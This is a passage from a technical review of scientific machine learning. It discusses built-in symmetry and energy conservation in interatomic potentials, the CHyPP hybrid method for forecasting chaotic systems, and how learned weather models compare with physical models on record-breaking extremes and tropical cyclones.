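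Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, roughly estimate how many rotated copies a network needs to learn rotation symmetry from data. Within one layer, an atom's surroundings matter out to about 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the energy can change substantially over about 0.1 ångströms. Covering a sphere of radius 4 with patches 0.1 across takes 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 orientations. That is feasible, especially as a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms at many angles. Learning that the order in which atoms are listed doesn't matter would be much harder, because 30 neighbours have 30! orderings, a number with 33 digits. Even "unconstrained" potentials almost always have that symmetry built in, along with symmetry under moving the whole molecule without turning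 it. The dispute is over whether to build in rotation symmetry and energy conservation.

Augmentation also leaves some error in the symmetry. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), this error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of randomly rotated copies, so a hundred times as many copies reduce it to a tenth. However, the same paper notes that dropping the symmetry constraint may make training easier.

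The most famous model to drop equivariance is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced AlphaFold 2's elaborate geometric module with one that works on raw coordinates. They had noticed that removing most of the old module's complexity affected accuracy only modestly, and they left out equivariance to keep the design simple. AlphaFold 3 beat strong specialised methods in all but one category.

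A leading model can therefore do without built-in rotation symmetry, but so much else changed at the same time that it is hard to tell whether leaving it out helped. AlphaFold 3 still produced molecules of the wrong handedness in 4.4% of cases on one benchmark. Rotation equivariance would not necessarily have prevented these errors, because no rotation turns a left-handed molecule into a right-handed one.

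### Does the advantage survive at scale?

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled comparison between a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and an equivariant version, using simulations of rigid objects that fall and collide. At each computing budget, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard one's. With less training data, the gap between them grew, but data augmentation closed it once the standard network had gone through the data thousands of times.

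Half the error is a large advantage, since by their fitted curve the standard transformer would need about 13 times the computing to halve its own. However, they counted idealised operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. Their equivariant network ran less efficiently on real hardware than the standard transformer, so much of the advantage could disappear in practice.

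Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested molecules, and their result is more favourable to built-in symmetry. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted the error to a power law:

error ≈ constant / (computing)^γ

A larger γ means extra computing reduces error more. It was 0.14 for an unconstrained network, 0.17 for one that uses vectors, 0.26 for GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles, and 0.40 for eSEN, which uses higher-order spherical tensors as *Cormorant* does. Ten times the computing would therefore cut the unconstrained network's error by 28% and eSEN's by 60%. On these figures, the gap widens with scale. The pattern also held for training time in hours.

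They also tried imposing the symmetry as a soft constraint, by adding a penalty to the loss for wrong answers on rotated copies. Training then took six times as much computation, and γ didn't change. Augmentation didn't raise γ either, even when they made 100 passes through 1% of the data.

These are the best results in favour of building in the symmetry, but symmetry may not account for the whole difference. GemNet-OC carries only scalars, yet it scaled better than the network that carries vectors, probably in part because each of its messages involves four atoms. The unconstrained network was also basic, and every model had to fit on a single graphics processor.

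The strongest evidence that a potential can do without built-in rotation symmetry comes from a much larger network. Bigi and colleagues trained PET, which lacks that symmetry and has 730 million weights. On Matbench Discovery, which tests how well a model picks out stable crystals, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925, where 1 is perfect. On one measure, PET also predicted crystal vibrations better than eSEN. For these scores, the team averaged PET's predictions over a set of rotations, but reports that this mattered only for the shapes of the crystals. On a separate test with organic molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. PET needed three times as many passes through the molecular data, but each pass took less computing, and the team estimates that the total was about the same.

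The two findings can both be right. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how fast fairly small networks improve, while PET is a single large, carefully designed network that differs from their unconstrained network in many ways. But PET does show that a potential can be among the most accurate without built-in rotation symmetry. There is still a good case for building the symmetry in when there is little data or training makes few passes through it.

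### Accuracy and long simulations

A model with a low average error can still produce an unreliable simulation. Each step applies the model to the positions from the previous step, so small errors can build up if they tend to be in the same direction.

Energy conservation matters most here. In physics, the force on an atom is minus the slope of the energy as the atom moves:

force = −∂E/∂(position)

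A potential that calculates its forces from this formula automatically conserves energy, apart from small errors due to the finite time step. But some potentials predict the forces directly, which makes them two to three times faster. Those forces may not correspond to any energy function, so atoms that move round a closed loop can come back with more energy than they started with, even if the forces are perfectly equivariant.

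Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, trained PET on liquid water with direct forces and with energy-based forces. The direct-force version had an average force error about 30% higher. When it was used to simulate isolated water, the water heated up by about 7 degrees every trillionth of a second. With ORB, a general-purpose model that also uses direct forces, the water heated up ten times faster. A thermostat could hold the temperature steady, but a strong one slowed the molecules' spreading about fivefold, which cancelled the speed gained by using direct forces. The team then used direct forces for most steps and corrected them with energy-based forces every eighth step. This gave essentially the same results as energy-based forces throughout, and took only about 20% longer than direct forces alone.

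Broken rotation symmetry did far less harm. In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning* (2024), PET's imperfect symmetry had essentially no measurable effect on simulated water. Applying a random rotation before each calculation removes any preferred direction on average, but there is no equally simple fix for direct forces.

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, checked 64 trained potentials against properties that the true energy must have. One check rotates a cluster of atoms. Another stretches a bond and compares the force with the slope of the energy. A perfect result scores 1, and the score falls exponentially as the error grows. Four of the models show that a potential can pass either check and fail the other:

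| Model | Rotation symmetry | Forces | Rotation score | Energy–force score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (large) | built in | from energy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PET-OAM-XL | learned | from energy | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| eSEN-sm-direct | built in | direct | 0.932 | 0.006 |
| ORB-v3 (direct, inf) | learned | direct | 0.000 | 0.208 |

A score of zero does not necessarily mean a large error, because the tolerance is strict and an error of eight times the tolerance already rounds to 0.000. PET's score shows that training on a huge dataset did not make it exactly symmetric, but it doesn't show that PET's energies change greatly as a molecule turns. ORB's energy–force score of 0.208 suggests that a model can learn some energy conservation from data, though not nearly enough. A version of ORB-v3 that calculates forces from the energy scored 0.823.

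Small symmetry errors can still matter for crystals, whose regular structure researchers often want to preserve. When Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues let about 257,000 crystals settle into low-energy structures, PET with energy-based forces kept the original symmetry in 70% of cases at a tolerance of 0.01 ångströms, and in 88% at 0.1. Titanium started in a cubic arrangement that is stable only at high temperatures, and changed to a different structure. An equivariant model would have kept it cubic, because the forces in a perfectly symmetric crystal cancel exactly, even if the arrangement is unstable. PET's small errors moved the atoms enough for them to reach a more stable structure. Researchers who want to study the original arrangement can prevent this by removing the part of the forces that breaks the crystal's symmetry.

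## A physical model corrected by learning: forecasting chaotic systems

PINNs and *Cormorant* build in laws that their designers take to be exact. Forecasters often have only approximate equations, which leave out some processes or contain a wrong coefficient. A hybrid model keeps such equations in a separate program and uses machine learning to correct the results. PARC and Buffalo planned work of this kind for PAI. *Combining Machine Learning with Knowledge-Based Modeling for Scalable Forecasting and Subgrid-Scale Closure* (2020) describes a hybrid method called Combined Hybrid/Parallel Prediction, or CHyPP, developed by a team from the University of Maryland and Texas A&M University that was probably also funded by PAI.

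### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

CHyPP is for chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time a small error typically takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. After T Lyapunov times,

error ≈ starting error × e^T

until the error is so large that the forecast is useless. An error of 0.1% takes about 5.3 Lyapunov times to reach 20%. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times, because e^2.3 is about 10. An imperfect model fails sooner than this formula suggests, since it adds new error at every step.

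### How CHyPP combines the two parts

Write u(t) for the state of the system at time t, a list of numbers such as the temperature at each point of a grid. The physical model takes in u(t) and calculates M[u(t)], its forecast for a short time Δt later. The learned part starts with a reservoir, a network of up to several thousand units with random connections that never change. At each step the units update their values, r, as follows:

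r(t + Δt) = tanh[ A r(t) + B u(t) ]

The matrix A holds the connections between units, about three per unit, and B feeds in the system's state. The function tanh keeps every result between −1 and 1. The team scaled A so that the effect of old inputs fades. The reservoir therefore holds thousands of different nonlinear mixtures of the system's recent states, some of which may be useful for forecasting.

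CHyPP's forecast is a weighted sum of the two parts:

forecast of u(t + Δt) = P · M[u(t)] + Q · s(t + Δt)

where s is the same list as r with every second entry squared. Without the squaring, reversing the sign of every input would reverse the sign of the reservoir's contribution, a symmetry that most physical systems lack.

Training sets only the weights in P and Q. It uses ridge regression, which minimises

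Σ |forecast − true state|² + β × (sum of the squared weights)

over the training data. The second term discourages very large weights, which tend to fit accidents of the data. Since the forecast depends linearly on the weights, a computer can find the best ones by solving a set of linear equations. This avoids gradient descent, which caused so much trouble for PINNs.

The regression gives more weight to whichever part is more accurate for each aspect of the forecast. The combination can hardly do worse than the physical model alone when predicting the training data one step ahead, because the regression could always leave M's forecast unchanged and set Q to zero. For a longer forecast, CHyPP feeds each output back as the next input. Small errors can then build up in ways that one-step training doesn't reveal, so the combination could in principle do worse than the physical model over a long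 period. CHyPP also doesn't enforce any physical law. Even if M conserves energy exactly, the learned correction can add or remove energy.

The basic idea predates 2020. Pathak, Wikner and colleagues (2018), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes*, joined a single reservoir to an imperfect model. In their most striking example, each part alone gave a useful forecast for only a fraction of a Lyapunov time, but the combination gave one for about four Lyapunov times.

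### Why the reservoirs are small and local

A single reservoir can't forecast a system as large as the atmosphere. It needs many more units than there are numbers in the system's state, and training it means solving one equation per unit, all simultaneously. On the team's computers, this became impossible at around 20,000 units, while the state of a global weather model contains about a billion numbers.

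CHyPP avoids this by dividing the system into regions, each with its own reservoir. Over one short step, only a region's immediate surroundings can affect it, so its reservoir needs only the state of the region and a strip on either side. In one test, each reservoir took in 20 neighbouring grid points and forecast the middle eight. The reservoirs train separately and can do so in parallel. At each forecast step, the program joins the regional forecasts into one global state, which the physical model and the reservoirs use for the next step.

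When the team made the test system longer and added reservoirs in proportion, the forecast error hardly changed. The physical model also reduced the need for overlapping strips between regions. With almost no overlap, forecasts from reservoirs alone stayed accurate for only about 0.5 Lyapunov times, but CHyPP still did well because the physical model carried information across the borders. Needing less overlap matters more in three dimensions, where even slightly wider strips add a lot of data.

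### What the tests found

The team's main test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, among other things:

∂y/∂t = −y ∂y/∂x − ∂²y/∂x² − ∂⁴y/∂x⁴

They treated this equation as the real system and used the same equation, with the second-derivative term 10% too large, as the imperfect physical model. A forecast counted as valid until its normalized error exceeded 0.2, about 15% of the error of a useless forecast. The figures for the physical model, the reservoirs and CHyPP are averages over 100 forecasts, and all times are in Lyapunov times.

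| Method | Length of training data | Valid forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect physical model alone | none | 0.48 |
| Parallel reservoirs alone | 22.5 | 0.44 |
| CHyPP, 16 reservoirs of 2,000 units | 22.5 | 3.35 |
| One reservoir alone | about 3,400 | about 3.35 |
| Correct physical model | none | 11 |

With very little data, the hybrid's forecasts stayed accurate about seven times as long as those of either part alone. A single reservoir without the physical model needed 150 times as much data to match it. This strongly supports DARPA's idea that prior knowledge can make up for scarce data. The gap narrowed with more data because parallel reservoirs kept improving long after CHyPP had levelled off, but CHyPP stayed ahead.

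However, the test favoured the hybrid because the physical model was wrong in only one simple term, which left the learned part a small local correction to make. An engineer who knew which coefficient was in doubt could estimate it from the data and might get close to the 11 Lyapunov times of the correct model. CHyPP is more useful when nobody knows what form the error takes.

The team's other test was closer to that situation. The "real" system was a simplified atmosphere devised by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, with large slow waves and small fast ones. The physical model left out the small waves. Real weather models have the same problem, because clouds and gusts are often smaller than a grid cell. CHyPP's forecasts lasted 3.4 times as long as the physical model's when both used the full grid, and 3.2 times as long when they used only every eighth grid point. Reservoirs alone got much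 worse on the coarser grids.

These results cover accuracy and data requirements, two of the things DARPA asked teams to measure. They provide little evidence about robustness, because the training data came from error-free simulations. They also don't test the stricter kind of generalization, because the forecasts started from the same kinds of states as those in the training data.

The group then applied the method to the whole atmosphere. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) describes a version whose physical part is SPEEDY, a low-resolution global model made for academic research. SPEEDY forecasts six hours ahead, local reservoirs, each with 6,000 units, correct the result, and the cycle repeats. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model that Combines Physics-based Modeling and Machine Learning* (2024)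 adds reservoirs for the ocean, which supply SPEEDY with sea-surface temperatures. SPEEDY can forecast large weather patterns for several days but was never meant for operational use, so improving on it doesn't show that a hybrid can beat the best forecasts.

### Weather forecasts with little explicit physics

Weather is a good test of DARPA's hypothesis because forecasters have well-established equations and decades of data. The usual benchmark is the physical model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses to produce a single high-resolution forecast and an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. The spread of the ensemble indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

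GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, is a neural network with no equations of motion. It takes in the state of the atmosphere, outputs the state six hours later and, like CHyPP, uses each output as its next input. ECMWF now runs its own learned system, AIFS, alongside its physical model. Physics still enters such systems indirectly. They train mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physical model, and most start from a state that a physical model helped to estimate.

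The learned systems now forecast ordinary weather better than physical models do. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble for temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 25% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast's was 17% lower, on a score that takes into account the whole range of forecasts. A standard statistical correction to ECMWF's forecasts reduced their error by 14%.

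NeuralGCM (2024) is the best-known hybrid. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds and other processes that the grid is too coarse to represent. The solver and network are trained together, whereas CHyPP corrects the output of a finished physical model. Wessel and colleagues found that NeuralGCM also beat ECMWF's ensemble, except in the first part of the forecast, when NeuralGCM's ensemble had too little spread. They could test it only on a coarse grid and on temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, which are easier to forecast than those near the ground. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with WeatherNext 2's.

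These results count against DARPA's view that conventional deep networks alone were unlikely to be enough, at least where data are plentiful. Few physical systems have a record like ERA5, but simulations can sometimes supply the data instead. Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, trained one network on 1.8 terabytes of simulated flows without giving it the equations. Its one-step error was about a seventh of the next best general-purpose model's, and it made plausible forecasts for kinds of flow missing from its training data. But its errors built up over longer forecasts, as they did in every network the team tried. The team suggests that hybrids may be needed to prevent this, and says that no model in the comparison could replace a numerical solver.

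### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested generalization in DARPA's stricter sense by hiding strong storms from a learned model. They used FourCastNet, an early model that took relatively little computing to train. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Because stronger storms have lower pressure, this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data in total. For comparison, they trained other copies on the full data and on data missing a random quarter but still containing the strong storms.

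They then made thousands of forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The copies that had trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. The copies trained without strong storms forecast pressures only barely below 980. They predicted that a storm would weaken when the forecast started after its pressure had already fallen below 988. They still matched the other copies on ordinary weather and on the paths of the storms, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem.

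A network can transfer some of what it learns from one place to another. Copies trained on strong storms from other oceans, but none from the western Pacific, did much better on western Pacific storms than copies trained without any strong tropical storms. In 3 of 13 cases, they were about as good as the copies trained on the full data. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because different processes drive them.

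Sun and colleagues doubt that built-in physics would have fixed this. They checked whether the forecasts obeyed gradient-wind balance, a relation between wind and pressure that holds approximately in real tropical cyclones. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, the forecasts broke it whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. Breaking the balance therefore doesn't explain why some copies failed and others succeeded, and a penalty that enforced it might not help with unseen storms. This is a good argument against relying on that constraint, but it applies less clearly to a hybrid that solves the equations of motion.

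In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. An area 100 kilometres across received an average of about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training data for that area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres. Similar storms with at least as much rain had occurred elsewhere in the northern hemisphere during the training period. The team found evidence that the networks had learned from those storms, but none that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the event well, so explicit physics wasn't a disadvantage here.

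Newer learned models forecast the paths of tropical cyclones very well but tend to underestimate the winds. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium range, while ECMWF's ensemble came closer. Part of the reason may be that tropical cyclones are also too weak in ERA5.

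Better data seem to have fixed much of that. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of past cyclones as well as on the state of the atmosphere. Its forecasts of a storm's path are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later. It also beats specialised regional models on intensity, without the fine grid that forecasters had thought necessary. It has run live since June 2025. However, the database includes very strong storms, so these results don't show how the model would handle a storm stronger than any it trained on.

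### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made the strongest case for explicit physics in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They collected every case in 2020 where heat, cold or wind at a place on land broke the local record for that calendar month, based on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events at neighbouring places. GraphCast and FuXi beat ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on temperature overall, but the physical model had lower errors on records at almost every lead time. The learned models underestimated heat records, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the heat exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near it.

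Wessel and colleagues replied in October that the comparison was unfair. The learned models in Zhang's study each give a single forecast, and training with squared error pushes that forecast towards the average of what might happen. If there is a 10% chance of 40 degrees and a 90% chance of 34, the forecast that minimises squared error is 34.6, even for a model that has estimated the chance of extreme heat perfectly. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast represents one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes reach 40. Comparing forecasts only when a record was broken therefore favours ECMWF's.

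Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by also counting false alarms and selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome. The physical model still performed better, but those checks also used single forecasts. Wessel's team avoided this problem by comparing ensembles, and found that the machine-learning models performed better. For the chance of a heat record three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's error was 24% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

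The learned models' advantage depends on which dataset the forecasts are judged against. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The main results use the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned both models. Judged against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead. Judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models were again better, by 7% to 10% at three days.

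Wessel's team has the better argument about heat, though their study covers one year and doesn't test cold or wind. Zhang's team had expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble with records and, according to Physics World, is now testing some. The reply also fits the hidden-storm experiment. A record at one place is often ordinary weather somewhere else, so a network can forecast it from what it learned there. Sun's team had removed strong tropical storms from every region, so their network had no examples elsewhere to learn from.

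Zhang's team recommended hybrids as one way to improve forecasts of extremes, but the evidence so far is limited. In Wessel's tests, NeuralGCM beat ECMWF's ensemble at most levels of heat, but the difference was not statistically significant for record heat. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the ensemble on records in the same year, although that comparison used temperatures near the ground. Retraining NeuralGCM on data without strong tropical cyclones would test more directly whether its equations help with events that have not happened in any region before.
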